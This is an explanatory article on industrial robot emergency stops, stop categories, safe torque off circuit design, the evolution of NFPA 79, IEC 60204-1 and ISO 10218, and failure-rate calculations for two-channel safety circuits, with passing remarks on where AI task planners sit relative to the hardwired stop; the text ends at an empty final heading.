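# Emergency stop and safe torque off in industrial robots and machinery

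## Emergency stops, stop categories and the rules behind them

An industrial robot is a motor-driven arm that a computer moves through programmed tasks such as welding, painting or stacking boxes. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American engineer George Devol filed the patent for the first one in 1954, and General Motors later used the resulting machine, the Unimate, in a die-casting plant. A robot can strike or crush a person, and its computer can break down or carry out a wrong instruction. Designers therefore give robots, like presses and conveyors, a way to stop that does not rely on the computer that moves them.

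An emergency stop is a stop function that a person starts with a single action, usually pushing a red button, to end or prevent a dangerous situation. It often uses safe torque off (STO), a function in the motor's power electronics that blocks the switching the motor needs to produce torque. Many robots also have spring-applied brakes, which an electromagnet holds open while current flows and springs close when the current stops. The brakes matter because a robot arm without motor torque can fall under its own weight.

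Emergency stops, stop categories and the rules behind them are older than the AI systems that some companies now use to assign work to robots. Those systems add a layer of software above the robot's own computer, and how much that layer matters for safety depends on where the stop acts.

### The chain of command and the circuit beside it

In this example, a robot arm works in a fenced area called a robot cell, lifting 20-kilogram castings out of a die-casting machine and setting them on a conveyor. A task planner at the top of the chain of command picks each job. It may be an ordinary scheduling program or a directing AI, meaning an AI system that assigns tasks or movements to robots. The motion controller, the computer that calculates and commands the arm's movements, turns the job into a path and sends each joint a rapid stream of targets. Each joint has a drive, the power electronics that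 convert supply current into the switched currents that run the joint's motor.

The safety circuit runs alongside the control chain. Wires lead from the emergency-stop button, a switch on the gate and perhaps a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) to a safety relay or a safety controller, which is a separate, certified programmable device that runs only safety functions. The relay or controller sends its output straight to the STO inputs of the drives, or to contactors, which are heavy electromagnetic switches in the supply line. Because this output bypasses the motion controller, the drive loses its ability to produce torque even if the planner has sent a bad job and the motion controller is executing it.

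A controller-independent stop works regardless of what the motion controller or any system above it commands. It can still use electronics. For example, a safety controller runs software, and safe torque off (STO) is implemented on a circuit board.

The boundary at the top of the chain is less clear. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the international robot safety standard ISO 10218, defines an industrial robot to include the arm, its controller and whatever people use to program it, including the hardware and software of its communications link. A planner that only queues finished programs falls outside this definition, but its network connection falls within it. An AI system that writes or alters the robot's programs might count as a means of programming it, but the definition leaves this unclear.

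### Three ways to bring an arm to rest

Engineers sort stops into three numbered categories by what happens to the motors' power. The scheme appears in NFPA (1997), an edition of the US National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, and the numbers have stayed the same since.

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motors. Suppose the tool of the casting arm is moving at 2 metres per second when someone hits the button. Once the safety circuit removes the power, the motors neither push the arm nor slow it. The joints keep moving against friction until the spring-applied brakes engage, and since each joint slows at its own rate, the casting drifts off its programmed path. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) reports that a sudden loss of power can also throw the internal mechanisms of machinery in general out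 of step with each other, and someone then has to resynchronise them before the restart.

Stop category 1 is a controlled stop with the motors still powered. The motors brake the arm along its path, and the casting comes to rest roughly where the program would have carried it. The circuit removes the power and lets the brakes close only after the arm has stopped.

Stop category 2 begins in the same way, but the power stays on. The motors hold the casting up, and according to Lenze's *Stop categories*, a drive maker's note, the motor "remains in speed and/or position control". Production can resume at once. The drawback is that keeping the arm still depends on the drive and the motion controller, either of which may be at fault in an emergency.

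An arm that slows evenly from speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in time *v/a* and distance *v*²/2*a*. Assume, purely for illustration, that the motors can slow the tool at 8 metres per second squared, while friction and brakes together slow it at only 4. From 2 metres per second, a category 1 stop then takes a quarter of a second and 25 centimetres, and a category 0 stop takes half a second and 50 centimetres. The category 1 stop is shorter here because the motors stay powered while the arm slows. Automation World rightly qualifies this point with "perhaps", because a category 0 stop can be shorter on a robot with strong brakes or a light load.

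In many installations, however, the motion controller or the drive carries out the slowing in a category 1 stop, so the first phase can depend on the same computer whose failure the stop should cover. Designers therefore put a timer in the safety circuit that removes the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has slowed, so that the last step of the stop doesn't depend on the controller. If the delay is half a second and a faulty controller keeps the tool moving at its full 2 metres per second, the tool travels one metre before the power is removed and, on the figures above, another half metre before it comes to rest. A category 0 stop would have needed half a metre in all. Some drives also monitor the slowing and remove torque early if the arm fails to follow the expected curve, which reduces the extra distance.

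Categories 0 and 1 may both serve as emergency stops. NFPA required every machine to have a category 0 stop, gave it priority over the others, and let the designer choose between 0 and 1 for the emergency function according to the application. Category 2 may not be used for emergency stops. Lenze limits it to changes of operating mode, and Automation World reported a global consensus that it is unacceptable for emergencies, giving the example of a stamping press that finishes its cycle and then waits, which would not protect someone whose hand is in the press.

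NFPA also required stop functions to work by de-energising a circuit. Current flows through the emergency-stop loop during normal operation, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut cable or a dead power supply interrupts it too, so the most common faults stop the machine. If the circuit instead had to be energised to stop the machine, those faults would disable the button without warning.

Lenze warns readers not to confuse stop categories with safety categories, which describe how a circuit behaves when one of its parts fails. The older European standard EN 954-1 and its successor, ISO 13849-1, number these safety categories. For example, a circuit of safety category 3, which keeps working after any single fault, can trigger a category 0 stop.

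### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The stop category describes how the motion ends. Robot standards separately distinguish three stop functions by what starts the stop, and CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of ISO 10218-1, has a clause for each.

A person has to trigger an emergency stop, whereas a safeguard such as a gate switch, light curtain or scanner triggers a protective stop automatically, whether or not anybody has noticed a danger. When a worker opens the gate of the casting cell, for example, the gate switch triggers a protective stop and the arm stops moving.

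The normal stop is the new entry. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by ISO robotics committee member Matthias Umbreit, describes it as a stop for everyday purposes, such as the end of a shift, that should bring the robot to rest safely without releasing its load. Umbreit adds that it should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Without a normal stop, people use the emergency stop to switch the robot off, and a category 0 stop at the end of each shift means the brakes close on a moving arm every day.

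If an AI directing a machine commands a halt and the motion controller obeys, the result is only a normal stop, unless the sensors and logic behind the command have been built and certified as a safeguard, in which case it can be a protective stop. It cannot be an emergency stop, because a person must initiate one. An AI vision system that tells a robot arm to wait when it spots a person in the cell is useful, but the cell still needs its gate switch.

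### What ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets the general rules for the emergency stop function on robots and most other machines. It applies to machines using any kind of energy, including electrical, hydraulic and pneumatic, and exempts only hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

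A single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop, without a menu, confirmation or second button. The emergency-stop clause in the 1997 edition of NFPA 79 did not include this requirement, but a later edition does. A contributor quotes the later edition in the forum thread *e stop switch best design*.

The emergency stop function must be available at all times and must override every other function in every operating mode. ANSI lists three modes for robots, teach (manual), play (automatic) and remote, and the button has to work equally well in each. In remote mode, commands usually come from an outside system. ISO also requires that the stop not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people or put out fires, a limit that people often overlook. Nor may it weaken other safety functions, and a note gives the example of magnetic chucks and braking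 devices that may have to keep running. If a magnetic gripper released a 20-kilogram casting when someone pressed the button, the falling casting would be a new hazard.

Once someone presses the button, the stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, normally by twisting or pulling the latched button back out. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. The clause applies to any start command, so it includes those from a directing AI. Resetting the button allows a restart but must not itself restart the machine.

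Under ISO 13850, start commands must have no effect during an emergency stop, and the reset itself must not start the machine. However, a planner with a full queue can send a new start command a second after someone releases the button. Other functions must prevent this, and the robot standards have separate clauses on start and restart interlocks and on single point of control, which means that while one person has local control of a robot, no other source can set it moving. According to an ISO note, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. A technician who enters the cell to clear a jam should isolate the power and lock the switch rather than rely on a pressed button, which a colleague outside can release.

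The emergency stop also must not replace safeguarding. The standard calls it a "complementary protective measure", an addition to the fences, gates and scanners that should already keep people away from moving parts. This is presumably because an emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger in time, is within reach of a button and presses it, whereas a gate switch needs none of that.

A further clause requires the designer to ensure that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to think about the consequences. This is achievable for the casting arm, because the arm halts, the brakes hold it, and at worst a casting is scrapped. It gets harder as the span of control (the part of the plant that one emergency-stop device stops) grows, since people may hesitate to press a button that halts forty machines. It may be impossible for robots that fall over without power,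 for which a separate standard is in draft.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

A stop that works on the day of installation may not work five years later, so the standards also grade how reliable a safety function must be. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a, the lowest, to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3 for machinery. Both rest on an estimate of how often the function will fail dangerously per hour of operation (PFH). The designer first determines the required level by judging how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The designer then has to show that the whole function reaches that level, from the button or sensor through the logic to the device that removes the power, because a good safety controller cannot make up for a poor final contactor. The level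 does not measure how quickly the machine stops, so even a PL e stop may be slow.

### How the hardwired rule loosened

The edition of the American standard NFPA 79 that GlobalSpec dates to August 1997 allowed only hardwired electromechanical components (buttons, relays, contactors and the wire between them) for a category 0 emergency stop. The stop could not depend on electronic logic, whether hardware or software, or on commands sent over a network. For a category 1 emergency stop, the rules were more lenient about the slowing phase, where electronics were hard to avoid, but electromechanical components still had to finally remove the power.

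The 1997 text already allows an emergency stop to be either category 0 or category 1, though some accounts of the period say otherwise. Automation World, for example, wrote in 2006 that the 2002 revision was the first to allow category 1.

The strict rule had a good argument behind it. A relay can fail in only a few ways, which an engineer can list, while software can fail in ways that nobody has thought of, and a network can delay or lose a message. But hardwiring had drawbacks. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007), a look back by an American trade magazine, gives the example of a machine with 20 emergency stops wired in series. When something in the chain opens, the machine stops, and on a large machine it can take a long time to find the device responsible. European builders and the process industries had already been using programmable safety controllers for some time.

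Electronics had a technical advantage as well as convenience. If a contact in a plain relay chain welds shut, the fault can go unnoticed until someone presses the button and the machine doesn't stop. Designers addressed this early on with combinations of relays that check each other. A programmable device can test itself and its wiring continuously.

NFPA's 2002 edition, published that July, addressed this argument. Its basic clause kept the 1997 wording but added an exception for electronic logic and communication networks that met certain conditions and were "listed" for the purpose, which in American usage means approved by a recognised testing organisation. Under the conditions reprinted by Control Design, the system had to shut down to a safe state after any single failure and stay down until someone had corrected the fault, and the correction could not start the equipment unexpectedly.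 The system also had to provide protection equivalent to that of a hardwired system. Electromechanical components still had to make the final removal of power, so a safety controller could now trigger a stop, but a contactor had to disconnect the power.

The next edition dropped that last requirement. In *Drive Emergency Stop*, a thread on the Eng-Tips forum, an engineer posting as PaulBr quoted an exception from a new copy of the 2007 edition. It allows drives or solid-state outputs designed for safety-related functions to be "the final switching element", which lets STO replace a contactor in the United States. A forum post is weak evidence for the text of a standard, but the post identifies the clause, and the exception is consistent with what drive manufacturers were already selling. A Siemens employee replied in the same thread that the company's drives no longer needed an upstream main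 contactor for this function. Another contributor, with 15 years in materials-handling equipment, still preferred to open a contactor. NFPA has revised the standard several times since, and the current edition is that of 2024, according to ANSI's *NFPA 79, Electrical Standard for Industrial Machinery*.

The international counterpart, IEC 60204-1, changed in the same way. The 1997 European version, which PaulBr quoted in the thread, required electromechanical components for the final removal of power in a category 1 emergency stop. The 2005 edition probably dropped this requirement when it left the design of safety-related circuits to the functional-safety standards. The requirement had certainly gone by the 2016 edition, which contains requirements for safe torque off. The 2025 robot standards refer to the 2016 edition as amended in 2021.

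The change matters for any plant in which software directs the robots, because it altered what makes a stop independent. Under the 1997 rule, a category 0 emergency stop was physically independent. One could trace the wire from the button to the contactor and see that no computer lay between them. Under the later rules, a manufacturer argues that the stop is independent and a testing body certifies it. Control Design describes a scheme from 2001, DeviceNet Safety, in which a safety protocol runs on top of an ordinary industrial network so that safety and standard devices share a cable. Safety protocols of this kind treat a late or corrupted message as a reason to stop, so a congested network should halt the robots rather than disable their buttons. The design is sound, but checking it means assessing software and its certification, which takes different skills from tracing a wire.

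### The 2025 robot standards

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of its robot standard, replacing those from 2011. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot as supplied by the manufacturer, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application or cell. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the revision took close to eight years and involved experts from over 20 countries (*Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025*, 2026). Because both parts apply to a particular kind of machine, they take precedence over general standards such as ISO 13850 wherever the provisions differ.

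The 2011 editions had asked for one level across the board, PL d with safety category 3, for all safety-related control functions. The new ones go function by function and assign each a default level. IBF Solutions reproduces some of the entries for robot applications:

| Safety function | Status | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
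| Protective stop | Mandatory | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective device is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function (a switch that a person holds in position while working near the robot) | Conditional | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Limits speed to at most 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop gets a lower grade than the protective stop because it is a complementary measure. Workers rely on the protective stop every time they open the gate, perhaps dozens of times a shift, and a failure puts a person next to a moving arm with no warning. The emergency stop should be needed rarely, and the person pressing it is already alert. In practice the two functions often end in the same STO circuit, and the shared part then has to meet the higher grade anyway. The case for a lower grade is weaker where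 the safeguards are less dependable than a fence and a gate switch, because workers then depend more on the emergency stop.

These levels are in Annex C of ISO 10218-2, "Safety function performance requirements", which the standard's contents list marks as normative, meaning part of the requirements. The corresponding annex in Part 1 is also normative, and CEN counts it among the provisions that satisfy the European requirement for safe and reliable control systems. IDEC lists Annex C as normative too, but IBF Solutions describes it as informative, meaning optional guidance. This disagreement matters less in practice because, according to IBF Solutions, a designer may depart from a default level after a more thorough, documented risk assessment. A cell with an emergency stop below PL c could therefore still conform, but somebody would have had to justify the lower level in writing.

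Part 1 also divides robots into two classes by the mass of the arm, the maximum force it can exert and its maximum speed. Class I is for weak, slow machines that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. Class II covers all other robots, including most industrial robots. The casting arm would fall well within Class II.

Both parts cover cybersecurity for the first time, "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", in the words of the foreword to Part 1. The addition follows from the history above, since a stop signal may now travel over a network and a safety controller may take its settings from a file, so someone who gets into the network may be able to interfere with the stop.

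An arm bolted to a driverless truck or a wheeled platform is an industrial robot under the definition in Part 2, but neither part covers the hazards of its driving around. The standard therefore covers the casting arm, but a cart that carries castings away from it needs other rules.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), dated 4 September and published on 7 September 2026, put the new editions of both parts on the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Following the standard remains voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove conformity in another way. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation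 replaces the Directive.

Standards like these are good evidence of what a committee of manufacturers, users and safety bodies thinks a machine should have, but poor evidence of what is installed in factories. ISO 10218-1 does not apply to robots made before its publication, and industrial robots can stay in service for well over a decade, so most of those at work today were built to the 2011 edition or an earlier one. Some machines still in use will have emergency stops wired under the 1997 rule, with a contactor. Standards also don't reveal whether the installer set the category 1 timer to half a second or five seconds, or whether a maintenance crew has since bridged the gate switch to save time.

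## How safe torque off works: circuit analysis and failure rates

Since standards bodies relaxed the hardwired rule, a drive can carry out the last step of an emergency stop electronically, by safe torque off (STO), without a contactor. IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in drives, defines STO as a function that "prevents force-producing power from being provided to the motor" (quoted in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a report from the research institute of the German accident insurers; Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019). The standard also sets requirements for designing, integrating and validating such drives (IEC, 2016).

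Werner and colleagues list 17 safety functions from the standard, including STO, and most of the others ultimately depend on it. Safe stop 1, the drive's version of a category 1 stop, slows the motor and then applies STO. A drive that monitors a speed limit can apply STO when the motor exceeds it. Schneider Electric's drive help page *STO* calls the function the final fallback for the others. A fault in the STO circuit can therefore disable several protections at once.

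### Six transistors and a rotating field

A typical drive converts alternating current from the mains into direct current and stores it in a capacitor. Six power transistors, usually IGBTs, then switch this direct current into the motor. They form three pairs, one for each of the motor cables U, V and W. The upper transistor of a pair connects its cable to the positive side of the capacitor, and the lower one connects it to the negative side.

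Current flows through the motor only when an upper transistor in one pair and a lower transistor in another are on together. When U's upper transistor and V's lower transistor are on, current enters through U and leaves through V, and the windings produce a magnetic field in a fixed direction. If the drive then switches V's lower transistor off and W's on, the field turns by 60 degrees in a motor with one pair of magnetic poles. Five more changes, in the right order, bring the field back to where it started, and the magnets on the rotor follow it.

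Robot motors often have several pole pairs. With four, a full cycle of switching turns the rotor by only a quarter turn, so running at 3,000 revolutions per minute takes 200 cycles, or 1,200 of these steps, every second. Real drives switch even faster to smooth the steps into continuous rotation, and a processor calculates the switching pattern.

A transistor of this kind conducts only while a signal reaches its control terminal, called the gate. If the signals stop, all six transistors switch off, the current falls to zero and the motor produces no torque. The capacitor stays charged and the processor can keep calculating movements, but its calculations no longer affect the motor.

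This arrangement also fails more safely than a contactor. Control Techniques, a drive maker, compares the two in its application guide *Safe Torque Off*. The three-phase mains supply already rotates, so a motor connected directly to it will run if the contactor welds shut. The direct current inside a drive does not rotate, so a transistor that fails and conducts permanently can only pass a steady current or short-circuit the capacitor, which blows a fuse.

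Werner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a study at their institute that examined the faults of the power circuit one by one. Transistors that short-circuit stop the drive from working, and transistors that stop conducting reduce or remove the torque. They rule out interference or a broken component producing a correct switching pattern by chance, because the pattern is too complex. They do not rule out a fault at the drive's control inputs that triggers the pattern generator, which could start the motor or speed it up. The block therefore has to act between the processor and the transistors.

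The safety of a torque-off circuit depends on where it blocks the pulses. Most ordinary drives have an "enable" input that tells the processor to stop producing pulses. Because this signal passes through a single processor, Werner and colleagues put its limit at PL b, which is too low for most machine safety functions. Some drives instead block the pulses in a logic chip after the processor. Control Techniques rejects this design too for safety purposes, because such a chip is as likely to fail dangerously as safely.

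The usual solution is to cut the power supply to the parts that carry the pulses. In many drives these are optocouplers, which send each pulse as light across an insulating gap. Without power, an optocoupler can't light up, whatever the processor sends it. A designer can also split the six pulse signals into two groups, one for the upper transistors and one for the lower, and give each group its own cut-off. Cutting off either group is enough, because the motor needs an upper and a lower transistor working together.

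### A two-channel circuit, step by step

Chip makers publish reference designs, which are tested example circuits that drive manufacturers can copy and adapt. Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) describes one with two STO inputs. Both must carry 24 volts for the motor to run, and if either drops to zero, the motor stops.

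The circuit acts on six gate drivers, chips that amplify the processor's pulses and pass them across an insulating barrier to the transistors. Each gate driver needs one power supply for its logic side, facing the processor, and another for its output side, facing the transistor. One STO input controls a switch in the logic supply, and the other controls a switch in the output supply. A gate driver that loses either supply holds its transistor off, so either channel alone can stop the motor.

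The gate drivers signalled the loss of supply 2.8 milliseconds after the engineers pulled the logic-supply input to zero, and 7.6 milliseconds after they did the same to the output-supply input. Most of the delay depends on the size of the capacitors in the circuit, which hold some charge after the switch opens. If both inputs drop together, the faster channel stops the motor. At 2 metres per second, a robot arm's tool travels about 6 millimetres in 2.8 milliseconds and 15 millimetres in 7.6.

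These figures show how quickly one laboratory board removed the drive's ability to make torque. They exclude the time the arm then takes to come to rest. Texas Instruments' full design guide, *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design*, reports almost the same values, 2.7 and 7.4 milliseconds, which come from an earlier version of the board. The guide also specifies a maximum response of 200 milliseconds, in which the tool would travel 40 centimetres. Other makers specify shorter times. Yaskawa's *V1000 Quick Start Guide* gives under 1 millisecond for one of its drives, and Control Techniques gives 20 milliseconds as an example of the maximum. A machine builder has to use the maximum specified for the actual drive.

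### Faults, test pulses and the limits of the software

A two-channel circuit tolerates one fault, but a hidden fault in one channel leaves the machine relying on the other. The design therefore includes a diagnostic chip, a small processor that checks for such faults while the motor runs. The table lists the main entries from the Texas Instruments fault analysis.

| Fault in one channel | Effect on that channel | How the fault shows |
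|---|---|---|
| Input isolator (the part that receives the 24-volt signal) stuck high | Dangerous: the channel ignores a stop signal | Test pulses stop arriving at the diagnostic chip |
| Input isolator stuck low | Safe: the motor loses torque | The drive stops |
| Supply switch does not turn on | Safe: the motor loses torque | The drive stops |
| Supply switch does not turn off | Dangerous: the supply stays on during a stop | The switch does not respond to the chip's own test pulse |

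One of the two sources of test pulses is the safety controller that feeds the inputs. It interrupts its 24-volt signal for less than a millisecond, up to 500 times a second. A filter keeps these short gaps from stopping the motor, but a gap of more than 2 milliseconds counts as a real stop. The design assumes that no gap lasts between 1 and 2 milliseconds. The diagnostic chip reads the signal before the filter, and if it detects no gap for more than 4 milliseconds, it treats the isolator as stuck.

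The chip also tests the supply switches itself, turning each one off for 200 microseconds at least ten times a second and checking that the output falls. A capacitor keeps the gate drivers running during each interruption. If either test finds a fault, the chip shuts down both channels, and the motor stops.

According to Texas Instruments' *Overview STO Concept TIDA-01599*, each supply switch receives its command through an AND gate, whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. One input is the filtered STO signal, and the other comes from the diagnostic chip. When a person presses the emergency stop, the STO signal goes low, so the gate's output also goes low, even if the chip's software has crashed with its own signal stuck high. The software can also switch the motor off by pulling its signal low, but it cannot keep the motor on when the STO signal is low.

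A crashed diagnostic chip is still a problem, because it can no longer detect a first fault before a second one occurs. According to the design guide, if the parts in both channels are stuck on, the drive will keep running normally even with both inputs at zero.

The analysis is only as reliable as its list of faults. The engineers used the fault models in IEC 61800-5-2, which specify how resistors, capacitors, transistors and chips can fail, and changed the circuit as a result. For example, they replaced one resistor in each input filter with two in series, because a short circuit in a single resistor would have bypassed the filter. They also replaced a supply switch whose output became unpredictable when its input wire broke. The testing body TÜV SÜD found the two-channel architecture generally suitable for SIL 3 and PL e, but it assessed only the concept. A drive built from it needs its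 own analysis of the circuit board, the power supplies and the diagnostic software, all of which Texas Instruments left out of scope.

Control Techniques instead uses a single channel with no fault monitoring. Its interface circuit is designed so that any single component fault either has no noticeable effect or disables the drive, so it does not need a diagnostic chip. The company reports that an official European testing body has verified its failure data. However, a single fault outside the drive can defeat the stop by putting voltage on the input wire. Control Techniques therefore asks users to shield the wire or route it separately, add a second way of cutting the power, or use one of its dual-channel models.

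Some drives can't test their cut-off paths while the machine is running. For these, Werner and colleagues cite maximum test intervals from IEC 61800-5-2 for parts duplicated between channels: one year for SIL 2 or PL d, three months for SIL 3 or PL e with safety category 3, and one day for PL e with category 4. They add that the machine's control system should require the test and prevent the machine from running if nobody has done it, so that safety doesn't depend on someone remembering it.

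### The jerk, the coasting and the live terminals

A permanent-magnet motor, the type common in robots, can still move under safe torque off if two transistors short-circuit at the same time, an upper one in one pair and a lower one in another. A steady current then flows through the windings and creates a fixed magnetic field, and the rotor turns until its magnets line up with that field. It turns by at most 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs, or 45 degrees for a motor with four, and then stays there. An induction motor, which has no magnets, produces no torque in this case.

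The effect of a 45-degree jerk depends on the gearbox. With an illustrative reduction of 100 to 1, the joint turns 0.45 degrees and a tool 1.5 metres from the joint moves about 12 millimetres, which could crush a fingertip between the tool and a workpiece. Without a gearbox, the same fault would swing the arm 45 degrees.

The double fault is unlikely while a drive is in regular use. A short circuit in one transistor trips the drive or destroys the transistor as soon as the motor runs, so each start reveals the fault. Control Techniques considers the risk significant only for drives that stay disabled for weeks or months, when one failed transistor could go unnoticed until another fails.

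STO also provides no braking, so the motor coasts. Schneider Electric warns that its "STO active" signal does not mean that the axis has stopped. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)*, a page from a drive manual, warns that a vertical load could fall.

Some machines are too dangerous to let coast. Werner and colleagues describe a sugar centrifuge whose drum, weighing tonnes, has gone out of balance and must stop as fast as possible. STO alone would leave it spinning. A timed category 1 stop is no better if a faulty drive speeds up the drum, so this machine needs a monitored category 1 stop.

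A coasting permanent-magnet motor also acts as a generator. Ragazzo, Dilevrano and colleagues (2023) compare two ways of shutting down such motors in vehicles. Leaving the transistors open, as STO does, avoids a jolt of torque and the risk of demagnetising the magnets. Short-circuiting the windings keeps the generated voltage from becoming dangerously high. If a drive uses STO with a fast-spinning motor, its designer has to check that the electronics can withstand this voltage.

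The drive and the motor terminals may carry voltage even at standstill, because the transistors block the current without physically disconnecting the circuit. Anyone who works on the wiring needs a separate isolating switch.

A setting on the Kollmorgen drive determines how an enabled axis can run again after STO stops it. By default, someone must first disable the axis, release STO and clear a fault, but with the other setting, releasing STO is enough. ABB's *ACS580-04* drive manual similarly warns that after a power cut, the drive may start without a new command if the STO circuits are closed and a continuous start signal is present when the power returns. A planner that keeps its start signal on while it waits for a robot would create this condition.

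### Three ways to trigger STO

A designer can connect an emergency-stop button to the STO inputs in three ways that differ in how much software lies between the button and the drive.

The simplest way to connect an emergency stop button to safe torque off is to wire two of its contacts directly to the two inputs. Pressing the button opens both contacts without involving software. Some drives don't allow this, and Kollmorgen requires a safety device rated at least PL d between the button and its inputs. On the Texas Instruments design, plain contacts would cause a false alarm, because the diagnostic chip would register a fault when it received no test pulses. Direct wiring also gives little warning of a welded contact, although a drive that compares its two inputs will detect one at the next press. The Kollmorgen drive reports a fault if the inputs disagree for more than 100 milliseconds.

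With a safety relay, pressing the emergency-stop button opens the relay's input, and the relay then removes the 24 volts from the STO inputs. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes this arrangement for a latching button, with a relay or safety controller that switches both poles of the 24-volt signal. In a traditional relay module, the contacts are mechanically linked, so a welded main contact holds a monitoring contact open and blocks the next reset. Traditional modules contain no software, but some newer ones have a processor with a fixed program that the installer cannot change.

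A safety controller runs a program that engineers write for the particular plant. It can combine signals from many buttons, gates and scanners and set which drives each of them stops. On the Schneider Electric system, the program requests STO by switching an input of a software block. The system also has a hardwired route, but it works only if a parameter in the safety controller is set to "activated", so the wire can be installed and still have no effect.

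If the controller sends its signal over a network, the stop also depends on the safety protocol's software at both ends. DGUV's *SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, a German guide to calculating failure rates, notes that a safety network with only one physical channel can still tolerate a single fault.

All three routes bypass the motion controller, but they differ in who can make a mistake. Direct wiring depends on an electrician, while a safety controller also depends on whoever writes, configures or updates its program. A plant should therefore control access to that program as strictly as access to the wiring.

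### Failure rates and the cause that two channels share

Each performance level and safety integrity level corresponds to a band of PFH, a function's rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. The table gives the bands from ISO 13849-1, and its last column converts them into the average time between dangerous failures for one function in use around the clock.

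| Performance level | Safety integrity level | PFH, per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The thousand-year figure describes a large number of drives during their working lives, not how long a single drive will last. Designers usually set the working life at 20 years, and the usual calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant over that time. Calculations for two channels make the same assumption, including the one in ISO/TR 13849-3, a 2026 ISO technical report. It uses Markov models, which represent a system as moving between states such as "both channels working" and "one channel failed".

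In an illustrative calculation, dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss occur in each channel of an STO circuit at a rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fraction β of these failures, here 2%, would affect both channels through a shared cause. The drive has no proof test, meaning a test that reveals hidden faults, during its 20-year life *T* of 175,200 hours.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in the university slides *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain how independent failures can disable a two-channel system. Either channel can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the system then fails if the other channel also fails before anyone has repaired the first. On average, the first fault stays hidden for half the period, or 87,600 hours. Excluding the shared 2% of failures, each channel fails at a rate of 0.98 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the chance that the second channel fails in that time is about 0.86%. The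 rate of double failure is 2 × 0.98 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.0086, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The shared cause adds β times λ, which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Written as a formula, the whole calculation is

PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

and the total comes to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single channel would have had a rate of 10⁻⁷, so the second channel cuts it by a factor of about 27. More than half of what remains comes from the 2% of failures that the channels have in common. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, an article by a chip maker, includes a diagram that makes the structure easy to see: the two channels appear side by side, and the common cause contributes separately from both.

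Testing more often does little to reduce the shared part. With a proof test every year, the independent part falls by a factor of 20, but the total only falls to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, because a shared cause disables both channels at once and a test can't find one failed channel before the other fails. A commenter on the Analog Devices blog gives 10% as the maximum β for a system without diagnostics. At that value, the total would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ with no proof test, and nearly nine-tenths of it would come from the shared cause.

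Shared causes include overheating, a surge on a common supply and a part that serves both channels. The Texas Instruments design guide gives an example of the last in its list of changes. The early board passed both STO signals through one two-channel isolator chip and one logic chip, so a single broken chip could have disabled both paths. The engineers then gave each path its own isolator and logic chip. Designers reach a low β through many such decisions, and β remains an estimate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), slides from an industry group, includes β in the related formulas for rarely needed functions, which give the probability that the function fails when needed.

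Texas Instruments gives a target PFH below 10⁻⁷ for its design but no calculated value, since it leaves both the failure-rate analysis and β to the drive manufacturer. Control Techniques gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for one of its STO inputs. If the system must meet SIL 3, it recommends connecting no more than 12 inputs to one control line, because a fault in one drive might enable every drive on that line. Twelve inputs total just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the SIL 3 limit, which leaves the rest for the button, the wiring and the safety controller.

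The failure rates of all the parts add up. If each of a robot's six joints has a drive like the one in the example, and the failure of any one drive counts as a failure of the stop, the drives alone contribute 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Werner and colleagues note that on some machines as many as 20 hazardous movements can threaten a person at one spot, and that the summed rate can then be too high to meet the required level. Their institute helped to develop a method that assesses each movement as a separate hazard, and ISO 13849-1 later adopted it.

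### A thousand robots for a year

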